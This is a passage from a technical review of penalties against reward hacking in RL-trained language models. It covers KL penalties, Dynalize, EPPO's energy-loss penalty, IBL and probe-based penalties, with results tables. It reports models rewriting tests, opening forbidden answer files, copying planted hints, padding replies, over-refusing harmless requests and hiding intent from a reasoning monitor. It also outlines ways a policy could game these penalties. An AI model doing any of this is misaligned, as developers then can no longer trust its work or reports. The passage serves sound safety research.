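### Penalties on the text

A penalty on text can target a specific feature. The simplest is length, which policies learn to pad because reward models often prefer longer answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined length corrections in methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Correcting for length changed how much quality the model gained for a given amount of KL, but it did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The paper also found that models with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. A tight KL penalty can therefore push a policy towards the shortcut that requires the least change.

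*Countdown-Code* tested a penalty on a specific hack. In its arithmetic game, the policy receives two files. One contains numbers, a target and a blank for the solution, and the other contains the test. The policy returns both files, so it can either find an expression that reaches the target or change something else so that the test passes. The experimenters first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain hacks. RL without a penalty then raised the hacking rate to 96%.

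A penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, subtracted from the reward of 1 whenever the policy hacked, held the hacking rate below 20% during training. Larger penalties worked better, and honest solving kept improving. A strict instruction in the prompt not to tamper also suppressed hacking, but honest solving fell to zero. Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning examples worked best, with hacking staying near zero and the policy solving about 78% of the problems.

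The penalty also reduced cheating on tasks outside the game. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a monitor model flagged as cheating fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems. This cheating was mostly copying expected answers from the visible tests, so the penalty's effect was not limited to file tampering. The HumanEval rate was still above the 3% measured before any of this training. The monitor's labels agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels.

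The experiment is a favourable case for two reasons. First, the detector misses no hacks. The reward formula identifies a hack by checking the true answer, and a plain comparison of the files would give the same signal, because in this game a wrong solution can pass only if the policy has edited a file. Second, the policy could solve many of the problems without hacking. This matters because standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the size of the reward when one rollout hacks and the other seven fail. A hack that earns 0.25 then gets the same advantage, about 2.65, as a hack that earns 1. A flat penalty smaller than the reward therefore has no effect on problems where only hacks earn reward.

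Most detectors miss some hacks, and the KL formula shows how much that can matter. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, suppose a check catches 99% of hacks and punishes them heavily enough to eliminate them. The hacks it misses have a reference probability of only 0.01%, yet the optimal policy still uses them 69% of the time. Catching 99.9% would reduce this to 18%. With β at 0.5, catching 99% is enough to keep the hack rate below 0.1%. The two penalties complement each other because a targeted penalty is good at removing common hacks and KL is good at keeping rare behaviour rare.

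Another response to missed hacks is to keep adding penalties. Dynalize, the method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, does this during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts and their reward scores, looks for bad behaviours that the reward model seems to score highly, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model then checks each of the 512 rollouts in a batch against the whole list of penalties, and each one that applies lowers the rollout's reward by 0.5. Dynalize removes penalties that no longer apply to any rollouts.

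A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained for 200 steps on two tasks that no program can grade. In clinical counselling, when the model was trained on the reward model alone, its score on an external benchmark peaked at 3.69 out of 6, then fell to 3.39 while the reward kept rising. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay". With Dynalize, the score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. In creative writing, the policy trained without penalties used the word "galactic" in almost every story and ended at 56.0 out of 100 on the benchmark, compared with 60.8 with Dynalize. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmarks, which might have biased the result, but two other judges of the counselling conversations agreed with it.

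The list of penalties suggests that the policy kept finding variants of the habits it was penalized for. Five of the twenty penalties from the counselling run describe the same habit, giving explanations the patient had not asked for, in slightly different words. In creative writing, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25 and had to be added again at step 45. Some of the overlap may come from a weak check for duplicates. But when the experimenters retrained the reward model on about 15,000 pairs that illustrated the known habits, the new policy hacked it too, mostly in new ways.

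Policies have also gamed penalties from text judges. *Countdown-Code* recounts that a model trained by Baker and colleagues learned to hide its intent in its written reasoning and kept hacking.

### Entropy and self-certainty

Some rewards depend on how sure the policy is of its next token. *Entropy* is highest when the probability is spread evenly over all tokens and zero when one token has all of it. *Self-certainty* measures how far the distribution is from an even spread. Both are borderline cases between output-level and internal statistics, because they can be computed from the output probabilities but not from the text alone.

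An entropy bonus is a KL penalty with a different reference. The KL divergence of a distribution over N tokens from the uniform distribution is log N minus its entropy, so rewarding entropy pulls the policy towards choosing tokens at random. Rewarding certainty does the opposite and risks collapse, because a policy that always gives the same answer with complete confidence has zero entropy whether or not the answer is right. If self-certainty is defined as the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the policy, it has no upper limit, because it goes to infinity as the probability of any token goes to zero. Without a separate reward for correctness, such an objective doesn't favour correct answers over equally confident wrong ones.

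### Output and internal penalties compared

| | KL penalty | Entropy or self-certainty | Text check or judge | Penalty on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is a function of | Output probabilities of the policy and the reference | Output probabilities of the policy | The words of the rollout | Activations of the policy or of a frozen reader |
| Does it target one behaviour? | No | No | Yes | Yes for a probe; only indirectly for a norm |
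| What it needs beforehand | A reference model and a choice of β | Nothing | A rule, or a description a judge can apply | Labelled or contrasting examples, for a probe |
| Cost per rollout | One pass through the reference model | Almost none | Almost none for a program; a full pass for a judge | Almost none on the policy's own activations; an extra pass for a frozen reader |
| Typical failure | Blocks learning, or permits a hack that pays well enough | Confident errors or random text | Hacks that the rule or judge misses | Missed hacks, and changed activations if the policy supplies them |

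A probe can be built from examples that do not show the exact hack. In a tool-use task where the policy could make a prohibited call, Fel and colleagues trained a probe on activations from the base model's own prohibited and permitted calls. They also built a difference-of-means direction from synthetic text that the policy had not written. The second method is more useful when developers do not yet know how the policy will cheat. A text judge with a general instruction to look for cheating has a similar advantage, so the choice between a probe and a judge depends on which makes fewer mistakes on training rollouts.

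### When a plain check is enough

One small public experiment compared a probe with the simplest possible output check. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO to work out sums from left to right, and planted a bug in the grader so that it also accepted the total from treating every minus sign as a plus. At first the model never produced that total, so RL had nothing to reinforce. The experimenter then printed the wrong total in the prompt as a hint, showed one example of copying it, and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps the model copied the hint every time, and its true accuracy fell from 64% to zero.

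A probe on the activations separated hacks from honest answers with an AUC of 0.998, but a program that compared the answer with the hint was right every time. The size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98, because the wrong totals were larger, and the model's output probability gave 0.91. Before the model had written anything, the probe's AUC was 0.565, close to guessing, so it gave no early warning either.

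We should expect this result whenever a program can easily recompute the right answer, because the hack is visible in the output however the model presents it. But a developer who had such a program would normally use it as the grader, which would remove the loophole. The person who wrote the string comparison had also planted the bug and so knew what to look for, which developers of real systems seldom do. A probe is more useful when the loophole is unknown and honest work is hard to verify. The experiment covered one small model with a single run per setting, and it tested only detection, without putting the probe in the reward.

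The experimenter tried to produce a less visible hack by requiring at least four lines of working before the answer. Copying the hint was no longer enough to earn the reward, and the easiest remaining hack was to write fake working that ended in the wrong total. The model never learned to do this. The hack rate reached 6% once and then fell, while accuracy rose from 78% to 91%, so there was no disguised hack on which to compare the probe with the string match.

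## Does penalising a layer statistic reduce reward hacking?

Developers can put a layer statistic such as a norm in the reward without collecting examples of hacks or describing the behaviour they want to discourage. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* reports the main test of this idea, using EPPO, a version of PPO that penalises changes in the energy loss of a model's final layer. Models trained with EPPO gave fewer padded and needlessly cautious answers, and judges preferred them to answers from models trained with a KL penalty. But the theory behind EPPO is weak, and a network could in principle bring its energy loss back to normal without changing its behaviour.

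### How EPPO works

Energy loss uses the *L1 norm* of an activation, which is the sum of its entries with minus signs ignored. The L1 norm of (3, −1, 2) is 6. For each token in a response, EPPO takes the L1 norm of the activation entering the final layer and subtracts the L1 norm of the activation leaving it. If (3, −1, 2) enters and (1, −1, 2) leaves, the energy loss is 6 − 4 = 2. The average over all the tokens is the energy loss of the response, and the penalty is:

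*shaped reward = reward − η × |energy loss of the policy − energy loss of the reference model|*

The weight η sets the strength of the penalty. EPPO computes and stores the reference model's energy loss once for each prompt, so that value must come from the reference model's own response. The penalty therefore compares the energy losses of two models on two different texts. It can grow because the policy writes something new, because training has changed the policy's activations, or both. PPO treats the reward as a plain number, so the penalty on the policy's own activations is detached, meaning that no gradient flows through it.

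The formula also penalises the policy if its energy loss falls below the reference value. This made little difference because energy loss rose throughout every run.

The penalty is based on the pattern described earlier, in which energy loss rose during RL, most of all in hacked responses. Most of the increase came from a fall in the norm of the final layer's output. Earlier layers sometimes showed a similar trend, but it varied more between models.

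These hacks are faults in chat responses, unlike the rewritten tests described earlier. GPT-4 labelled a response as a hack if it contained a lot of irrelevant material, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or kept repeating itself. When a user asked what soil suits a cactus, the model trained with ordinary PPO answered and then explained how to move a succulent outdoors. When a user asked why serial killers had escaped capture for so long in the 1970s and 1980s, the same model refused and recommended professional help. Two human annotators checked 200 responses and agreed with GPT-4's labels 97.5% of the time.

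### The theory

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* explains the link to hacking through *mutual information*, which measures how much the prompt tells you about the response. A model that gave the same reply to every prompt would have a mutual information of zero. The main theorem gives an upper limit:

*mutual information ≤ average of (ΔE + α)² / (2σ²) + log √(2πσ²)*

Here ΔE is the energy loss, σ is a positive constant, and α is the layer's average output norm minus its average input norm. As long as ΔE is below −α, raising ΔE lowers the limit. The researchers conclude that a large rise in energy loss reduces how much the response can depend on the prompt.

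However, −α is the average energy loss, so the average of (ΔE + α)² is the variance of the energy loss. The limit therefore depends on how much energy loss varies between prompts, not on how high it is. If three prompts have energy losses of 30, 40 and 50, and RL raises each by 40, the limit stays the same.

The condition that ΔE must be below −α also excludes the most important cases, because hacked responses have a higher energy loss than normal ones and so tend to lie above the average. The paper acknowledges that more energy loss raises the limit in this range, and it leaves the effect on relevance as an open question.

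The theorem can't be true as stated, either. If every response had the same energy loss, the variance would be zero, and choosing σ = 0.1 would give an upper limit of about −1.4 on mutual information, which is never negative. One faulty step in the proof assumes that the output norm varies no more than the energy loss. That fails when the input and output norms rise and fall together, because their difference, the energy loss, then varies less than either norm.

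A direct measurement gives better support. The researchers measured how much each response depended on its prompt by comparing the response's *perplexity* (how unexpected the text is to a language model) with and without the prompt. The measure is the percentage by which the prompt lowers perplexity, so a drop from 20 to 5 counts as 75%. In three models, responses with an excessive energy loss depended less on their prompts. This is a correlation, but it doesn't depend on the theorem.

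The EPPO paper also interprets the method as entropy-regularised RL (RL with an entropy bonus). It derives the same upper limit for the entropy of the model's outputs and argues that EPPO stops this entropy from falling too far. But the entropy can still fall while its upper limit stays high.

The proof also assumes that each prompt completely determines the response. Under that assumption, the entropy in the formula only measures how responses differ between prompts, whereas an entropy bonus rewards variety in the responses to a single prompt. The assumption didn't hold during training, because the policy sampled its responses at random. Entropy regularisation is therefore at most a loose analogy for what EPPO does.

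### What the experiments found

The researchers trained Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B on dialogue and on summarising Reddit posts, using a reward model to supply the reward. They compared EPPO with ordinary PPO, PPO plus a KL or length penalty, and several methods for building better reward models. GPT-4 chose the better response in each pair, judging every pair twice with the order swapped.

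The table shows the percentage of comparisons that EPPO won, tied and lost for Llama3-8B. The helpful and harmless prompts come from the dataset used in training, and AlpacaFarm is a separate set of general instructions.

| EPPO against | Helpful | Harmless | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 72 / 19 / 9 | 69 / 20 / 11 | 62 / 24 / 14 | 81 / 10 / 9 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76 / 17 / 7 | 78 / 12 / 10 | 68 / 20 / 12 | 66 / 21 / 13 |
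| PPO with a KL penalty | 59 / 30 / 11 | 46 / 33 / 21 | 51 / 29 / 20 | 57 / 25 / 18 |
| PPO with a length penalty | 69 / 22 / 9 | 52 / 30 / 18 | 58 / 26 / 16 | 46 / 32 / 22 |

On all three dialogue sets, EPPO beat ordinary PPO more often than it beat the reference model. This suggests that RL without a penalty left the model worse than it was at the start. Ordinary PPO's win rate against the reference model also dropped sharply late in training, which is consistent with this explanation. A KL penalty prevented the drop but limited the improvement. EPPO's main advantage over the KL penalty is therefore that the model learned more, and the paper doesn't show that it hacked less.

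The comparison with KL seems fair because the researchers tried five KL coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.5, and the table compares EPPO with the best-performing one on AlpacaFarm and the summaries. EPPO also came out ahead on the other three models, although its lead was narrow on Mistral-7B's harmless prompts, where it won 36% of comparisons and lost 34%.

EPPO's η also needs tuning, and the researchers chose it from eight values between 5 and 40. Performance was best at 35 for dialogue and 25 for summaries, though they describe the results as fairly robust to this choice.

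Like GPT-4, two human annotators preferred EPPO to the KL penalty when they compared responses from Llama3-8B without knowing which method had produced them. They chose EPPO in 49% of AlpacaFarm comparisons and the KL penalty in 19%. For summaries, the figures were 51% and 20%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar results.

The direct evidence about hacking is less precise. GPT-4 labelled many of the ordinary PPO responses as hacks, and these had unusually high energy loss. Such responses almost disappeared from the plots with EPPO, but the paper doesn't report hacking rates. For summaries, where GPT-4 struggled to recognise hacks, the labels came from InfoRM, a reward model that some of the same researchers developed. Annotators agreed with those labels 95% of the time.

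EPPO also helped when combined with a better reward model. When both policies used InfoRM, the one with EPPO won 60% of comparisons on harmless prompts and lost 15%. On helpful prompts, it won 46% and lost 17%.

The experiments do not establish that the final layer's energy loss is what matters. The researchers did not train with the same penalty on another layer, which would test whether the choice of layer matters. They also did not train with a penalty computed by running the policy's text through a frozen copy of the reference model, which would test whether the penalty has to use the policy's own activations.

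There are few, if any, independent tests of EPPO. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends the energy-loss signal for monitoring training because it takes little compute. The survey calls the signal reliable, but bases this on the original results and the theorem. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, by Hong, Lee and colleagues, traces overoptimisation mainly to an excessive spread of the reward model's activation norms. This also links norms to reward hacking, but it doesn't confirm the finding about the policy.

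### Can a policy game the energy-loss penalty?

GPT-4's labels provide some evidence that the policies did not game the penalty. GPT-4 judged the text without using the energy loss, so if EPPO had taught a model to keep padding its answers while its energy loss stayed normal, GPT-4 should have labelled those answers as hacks. But it looked only for the three habits on its list. The researchers didn't search for other hacks with normal energy loss or train a policy to find any.

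A policy could lower the penalty by adding text, because EPPO averages energy loss over tokens. Suppose the reference value is 40 and a hacked response has 100 tokens with an average energy loss of 80. If the policy adds another 100 tokens with an energy loss of 40, the average falls to 60, which halves the penalty. Many reward models already give higher scores to longer responses.

Averaging could be a bigger problem in coding, where one line that disables the tests may be part of a long, otherwise normal program. There is also less reason to expect high energy loss in that case. The proposed explanation for high energy loss is that hacked responses lose their connection to the prompt, but code that overwrites a particular test function is closely tailored to the prompt. The researchers ran no coding experiments, so their results don't show whether EPPO would discourage this kind of hack.

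The policy's activations could also change while its text stays the same. The following construction, which is not from the paper, shows that this is possible. It requires a transformer with two common features:

- The network applies RMSNorm or a similar normalisation before each block reads the residual stream and again before the output layer. (The argument ignores the small constant that prevents division by zero.)
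- The input embeddings and the output layer have separate weights.

Halving the input embeddings and every matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream halves all the norms in the stream without changing the output probabilities. Each token's vector starts at half its old size. The first block normalises this vector, so it reads the same input as before but adds half as much to the stream. The same happens in every later block.

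Suppose the final layer's input norm is 400 and its output norm is 320, so the energy loss has risen to 80 from a reference value of 40. If both norms then halve, to 200 and 160, with no change in the model's behaviour, the energy loss returns to 40 and the penalty falls to zero. A KL penalty would stay the same because it depends only on the model's output probabilities.

The change can reverse which response gets the larger penalty. Suppose a hack has an energy loss of 80 and an honest response has 60, with a reference value of 40 for both.

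| | Hack: energy loss | Hack: penalty | Honest response: energy loss | Honest response: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before halving | 80 | 40η | 60 | 20η |
| After halving | 40 | 0 | 30 | 10η |

The honest response now gets the larger penalty, because its energy loss has fallen below the reference value.

There is no evidence that training shrinks the residual stream. Because EPPO's penalty is detached, such shrinking could arise only as a side effect of other updates. Even a small amount would matter, since shrinking the residual stream by 10% would lower every energy loss by 10%.

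Researchers could check for this by comparing the policy's energy loss with the reference model's on the same text, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

### A penalty computed by the reward model

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), a team that includes most of the people behind EPPO, introduced a penalty called IBL in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. IBL uses the internal representations of the reward model InfoRM, rather than the policy's activations, to measure how far a response is from the reference model's usual responses.

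An ordinary reward model can learn to reward features that happen to accompany good answers, such as length. InfoRM tries to prevent this by compressing the prompt and response into a short vector, typically with 128 entries, and computing the reward from that vector alone. Training fits InfoRM to people's preferences and also penalises it when the distribution of its vectors differs from a standard normal distribution. This penalty discourages it from storing information that doesn't help to predict those preferences.

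Before RL, Miao and colleagues run a sample of the reference model's responses through InfoRM. They compute the average vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the entries vary and how they vary together. For a new response with vector s, the penalty is its *Mahalanobis distance* from the average:

*distance = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))*

With a single entry, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, a shift counts for more in directions where the reference responses vary little. For example, if two uncorrelated entries have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a shift of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 in the first entry and 5 in the second.

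The shaped reward is the InfoRM reward minus γ times this distance, where γ (gamma) is a weight. The penalty adds little computation because the reward model has to process every response anyway.

Across four models and 15 datasets, Miao and colleagues found that hacked responses were much further from the average than normal RL responses were. The choice of distance mattered, because ordinary straight-line distance did not separate the two groups in a test with Llama2-7B. Outliers in a standard reward model were also not reliably hacks, so the same penalty may not work with every reward model.

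The next table compares IBL against no penalty and against a KL penalty on Llama3-8B. All the policies used InfoRM as the reward model, and GPT-4 was the judge. PKU-SafeRLHF is a set of prompts about unsafe requests.

| IBL against | Helpful | Harmless | AlpacaFarm | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 25.8 / 53.4 / 20.8 | 43.6 / 38.5 / 17.9 | 25.7 / 52.5 / 21.8 | 42.2 / 40.7 / 17.1 |
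| KL penalty | 62.4 / 20.8 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 42.0 / 26.0 | 50.2 / 38.6 / 11.2 | 31.7 / 43.5 / 24.8 |

IBL made little difference on helpful prompts and AlpacaFarm, where InfoRM had already removed the visible hacking. It helped more on the two safety datasets, where some hacking remained. However, IBL beat KL by a wide margin on helpful prompts and AlpacaFarm, and by only 6 or 7 points on the safety datasets. This suggests that KL controlled the hacks almost as well but blocked more useful learning on ordinary requests. The other three models showed a broadly similar pattern.

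Miao and colleagues also use the distance to monitor training. They count the responses that would be less than 1% likely under the reference distribution, and treat a sudden rise in that count as a sign of hacking. Stopping a run when the count rose gave better results than a KL penalty, without adding a penalty to the reward. The count stayed low throughout training with IBL, but this is weak evidence about hacking because IBL penalises the same distance. GPT-4's labels and preferences are better evidence because they don't depend on InfoRM's vectors.

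### Why distance might signal an unreliable reward

The theoretical argument for IBL comes from *pessimistic* RL, which assumes that the reward model may be wrong and trains the policy against the worst plausible version of it. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the entries in the vector s. The preference data can't determine the weights exactly, so a range of weights is plausible. In directions where the data varies little, the weights are especially uncertain. The lowest plausible reward is then:

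*estimated reward − constant × √(sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s)*

If the average vector is zero, the square root is the Mahalanobis distance, so IBL has the same form as a pessimistic reward. Distance from the average measures how little information the data provides about a response.

The proof's assumptions hold only roughly in the experiments. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum, but InfoRM computes it with a small neural network. It also assumes the preference data came from the reference model, but the experiments used an existing dataset from Anthropic. Pessimism is therefore a plausible explanation for the results, and a more direct one than the theorem behind EPPO.

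The same simplified model shows why γ is hard to choose. At a given distance from the average, the largest gain in reward is that distance multiplied by the standard deviation of the reward among reference responses. If γ is larger than this standard deviation, the penalty outweighs any gain from moving away from the average, but if it is smaller, moving further in the best direction always raises the reward net of the penalty. In practice, Miao and colleagues still found hacking with γ below 0.1 and recommend 0.1, because a larger value would restrict learning more than necessary.

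### What a policy can still exploit in IBL

InfoRM's weights stay fixed while the policy trains, so the policy can lower the distance only by writing something different. But it could still find a hack that InfoRM maps to nearly the same vector as a good and fairly typical response. Both the reward and the penalty come from that vector, so the hack would get a high reward and a low penalty. A probe on a different model might detect the hack, because that model could have different errors.

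IBL also measures distance from the reference model's typical responses, not hacking itself, so a good response of an unfamiliar kind gets a larger penalty, much as it would with KL. A policy can reduce the penalty by becoming more uniform than the reference model. With 128 entries, a typical reference response is about 11 units from the average, while a response exactly at the average has no penalty. EPPO instead compares each response with the reference model's value for the same prompt and penalises a difference in either direction.

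## Where has a probe-based penalty stopped reward hacking?

Unlike a norm or a distance, a probe can target one kind of cheating. Probe-based penalties have reduced reward hacking on two tasks. In a number game with a forbidden answer file, they almost eliminated the cheating. In a coding task where models could overwrite the tests, the best version cut hacking from 75–100% of attempts to 15–25%. Two other experiments used probe scores as the main reward, one to train models to avoid harmful answers and the other to train them to correct false claims. In all four experiments, a program or another model could recognise the bad behaviour without looking inside the network, so the results don't show that developers need a probe to prevent it.

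### A forbidden answer file

Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model reads the numbers from a file. The prompt gives an interval that contains the target and forbids the model to open a second file, which contains the exact target. The reward for a correct answer is 1 on the first attempt, 0.9 on the second and 0.84 on the fifth, and a rollout that never finds a correct answer gets 0.

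Opening the file increases the reward because it saves guessing. But the policy can also earn the full reward by permitted means, because the target is always the lowest number in the interval. The reported rate of "honest" solving counts every solution reached without opening the file, including those from a policy that has learned this pattern. Many real tasks have no such easy alternative to cheating.

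To score a rollout, the researchers project the layer-19 activation at every token onto a direction that represents cheating, and keep the highest value, M. Taking the maximum means that a long stretch of ordinary text can't dilute one suspicious step, as it could with EPPO's average. They then standardise the scores within each group of 32 rollouts:

*s = (M − group mean of M) / group standard deviation of M*

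*shaped reward = reward − λ × s*

The weight λ is 0.4, but it shrinks when the rewards in a group vary less than they did at the start of training. If every rollout in the group earns the same reward, λ is zero.

Standardising makes the penalty per cheat largest when cheating is rare. Suppose 5 of the 32 rollouts open the file, close to the rate before training, and the reader gives those five the same high score and the rest the same low score. At full strength, each of the five loses 0.93 and each of the others gains 0.17. A cheat that solved the problem immediately ends up with a reward of 0.07, less than the 0.17 for an honest failure. If 16 of the 32 open the file, each loses 0.4 and each of the others gains 0.4. A successful cheat then gets 0.6, more than the 0.4 for an honest failure but less than the 1.4 for an honest success.

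With a reader this accurate, a successful cheat scores below an honest failure only when fewer than 20% or more than 80% of the group cheat. The cheating rate was about 15% when training started, so the penalty may work less well on a model that cheats more often at the start. Although the penalty can stop a policy from learning to cheat, it can't correct one that always cheats, because when every rollout in a group opens the file and solves the problem at the first attempt, the rewards are equal and λ is zero.

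Fel and colleagues compared a detached penalty on the policy's own activations, an attached one, and a penalty from a frozen reader. As the direction, they used either the tool-call probe described earlier or a difference of means from synthetic solutions to software tasks. They ran each method three times, for 150 updates of 512 rollouts.

| | Countdown: opened the file | Countdown: solved honestly | Chess: opened the file | Chess: solved honestly |
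|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | About 15% | Not given | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty on the policy's own activations | Close to 0% | 96–98% | At most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty from a frozen reader | Close to 0% | 96–98% | At most 0.4% | 71% |

Under ordinary GRPO, cheating reached 100% in about ten updates. The attached, detached and frozen versions of the probe penalty all suppressed cheating within about ten updates, although the attached version did more damage to the original probe. With a penalty along a random direction, cheating rose as it did under ordinary GRPO, so the suppression came from the information in the probe's direction and not from the extra term in the reward.

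*Screening*, which drops cheating rollouts from the update instead of penalising them, worked in only one of three runs. A dropped rollout never receives a negative advantage, so screening removes the reward for opening the file without directly discouraging it.

The chess columns show whether the effect carries over to a task the policies had not trained on. Each of 512 puzzles came with a forbidden file containing the best move. The policies that had learned to cheat at Countdown also cheated here, while the penalised ones almost never did. Honest solving also improved by more than the drop in cheating can explain. If every puzzle on which the untrained model cheated had become an honest solution, the honest-solving rate would have risen from 26% to 56%, but it reached 71% with the frozen reader.

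It is unclear why the frozen reader did best at chess, partly because the paper is inconsistent about which model it was. The method description names Qwen3.6-35B, a separate and much larger model with its own direction, but the results call the reader "frozen-base", which suggests a copy of the policy from before training. The larger model is more likely because it is named explicitly. If so, the reader could have done best because it was a more capable model, not because it was frozen.

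Fel and colleagues did not compare their probe penalties with a penalty on the text. A simple program could detect this cheat almost exactly and subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever the policy opened the forbidden file, as *Countdown-Code* did for edited files in its own version of the game. The transfer to chess is more interesting, but without a policy trained on a text penalty, we can't tell whether it depends on using a probe.

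### Overwriting the tests

Wu and Tang used their shortcut direction in the coding task described earlier, where a policy can overwrite the function that tests its code. They call the method *Advantage Modification*.

The sentence pairs leave out programming so that the direction would represent the idea of a shortcut and not the vocabulary of code. The published examples are still close to reward hacking in meaning. In one, the writer plans to close support tickets without fixing anything, because the metric counts closed tickets. In another, the writer plans to include the keywords an evaluator looks for, regardless of what else is in the answer. The direction may therefore represent gaming a measure more than taking shortcuts in general.

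During training, they average each rollout's activations over layers 60–75% of the way through the network, project the result onto the direction, and standardise the scores within the group of 16 to get z. Only rollouts with a positive z pay a penalty. Wu and Tang tested two forms of it:

*additive: shaped reward = reward − α × z*

*multiplicative: shaped reward = reward × (1 − α × sigmoid(z))*

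The sigmoid function turns a positive z into a number between 0.5 and 1. The weight α was 2 in the main experiments.

At that weight, the bracketed factor in the multiplicative form lies between 0 and −1 when z is positive, so a successful hack with a positive z gets a reward of zero or less. With z at 1, its reward falls from 3.5 to −1.6. A program that compiles but fails the tests gets 0.5, or zero or less if its own z is positive. Under the additive form, the same hack keeps 1.5, so hacking still gets a higher reward than failing. Even if the direction separated hacks perfectly, the additive penalty would push a successful hack below 0.5 only while fewer than about 31% of the group hacked, and in this task many rollouts try to rewrite the tests from the first step.

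The same arithmetic helps explain the results of varying α on Phi-4-mini-instruct. With the multiplicative form and α at 1, a hack with z at 1 still earns 0.94, and the trained model hacked 84.0% of the time. Raising α to 2 cut this to 24.9%, and larger values made little further difference. Wu and Tang themselves attribute the multiplicative form's better results to its focus on high-reward rollouts. The additive form subtracts the same amount whatever the reward, and at α = 5 it lowered accuracy on honest work.

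The penalty is applied before GRPO computes the advantages. For example, suppose that in the earlier group of four rollouts, the reader gives a high score to B, which rewrites the tests, and the same low score to the other three. B's z is then 1.73.

| | Reward | Advantage without a penalty | Advantage with the penalty applied before normalisation | Advantage with the penalty applied after normalisation |
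|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: honest solution | 3.5 | 1 | 1.42 | 1 |
| B: rewritten tests | 3.5 | 1 | −1.41 | −0.70 |
| C and D: failures | 0.5 | −1 | −0.01 | −1 |

Applying the penalty before normalisation lowers the group's mean reward, so the honest solution gains and the failures end up close to neutral. If it were applied afterwards, the update would discourage honest failures more than the hack.

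The next table gives the percentage of LeetCode test problems that each trained model hacked when it could overwrite the tests, then the percentage it solved when it could not.

| | Phi-4-mini-instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9 / 1.2 | 78.9 / 1.9 | 79.0 / 11.5 | 75.2 / 14.0 |
| Suppression during generation | 72.3 / 6.1 | 53.4 / 3.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
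| Judge model | 31.6 / 8.1 | 23.6 / 4.3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Additive penalty | 64.8 / 4.2 | 47.8 / 3.0 | 47.9 / 13.2 | 44.0 / 16.2 |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9 / 12.0 | 15.1 / 5.1 | 18.1 / 20.1 | 16.0 / 24.5 |

The multiplicative penalty did best on all four models and preserved most of the benefit of ordinary training. When trained with no way to overwrite the tests, Phi-4-mini-instruct solved 15.2% of the problems and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 6.8%.

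False alarms could have hurt training, because the multiplicative penalty removes the whole reward from any honest solution with a score just above its group's average. To measure this effect, Wu and Tang also applied the penalty in training runs where hacking was impossible. Phi-4-mini-instruct solved 15.0% of the problems and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 6.8%, almost the same as without a penalty.

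Suppression during generation removes the shortcut component from the activations while the policy writes its rollouts, without changing the reward. It was the weakest method on both models it was tested on. Wu and Tang suggest that training can still change the weights so that the model takes the shortcut without using the blocked direction. They explain the judge's results the same way, but that explanation doesn't fit, because the judge's penalty lowered rewards during training.

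The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, which was asked in general terms whether the rollout seemed to exploit the evaluator. It beat the additive penalty by 33 points on Phi-4-mini-instruct and 24 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but lost to the multiplicative penalty by 7 and 8 points respectively. Changing the formula while keeping the same internal signal made a 40-point difference on Phi-4-mini-instruct, so the choice of formula mattered more than the gap between the judge and the best internal penalty. Showing which signal is better would require applying the multiplicative formula to the judge's verdict.

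The paper says it scores the activation of "the prompt's last-token", which can't be right. Every rollout in a group has the same prompt, and a language model computes a prompt token's activation without using later tokens, so all 16 scores would be identical, z would be zero, and the penalty would do nothing. Elsewhere the paper refers to each rollout's own activations. The researchers probably scored the rollout's last token, since they computed the direction from the last token of each sentence. Anyone reproducing the method needs to know which tokens to score, because a score from a single final token would be easier to evade than one from the whole program.

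Wu and Tang chose α from the results on Phi-4-mini-instruct, so the result for that model may be too favorable, but the same value worked on the other three models. Some hacking remained on all four. The direction may have missed those hacks, or the penalty may not have discouraged them enough, and the hack rates alone don't show which. Wu and Tang also acknowledge that a developer could more easily block the model's access to the tests, which they left open to study hacking.

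### A probe score as the whole reward

In both of these tasks, the policy also received a separate reward for doing the work. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues removed that reward and trained models on a probe-based harmfulness score alone, with a KL penalty towards a teacher model to limit other changes. Because there was no task reward to hack, the experiment tests only whether lowering an internal score makes the behaviour itself rarer.

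The experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its refusals removed. The probe direction was the difference between the mean activations for harmful and safe answers. Each token's penalty was the sum of the harm scores from that token on, with later tokens weighted less. Summing over only the next 1 to 10 tokens worked better than summing over the next 100, which spread the penalty across the whole start of the answer.

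They compared this with an earlier method by Libon and colleagues, which uses an attached penalty and refits its probe after every update. The table gives average harmfulness on a set of harmful requests, scored by a judge model from 0 to 1. For the second column, the researchers forced each answer to begin with words agreeing to the request. The last two columns give the share of safe requests that the models answered.

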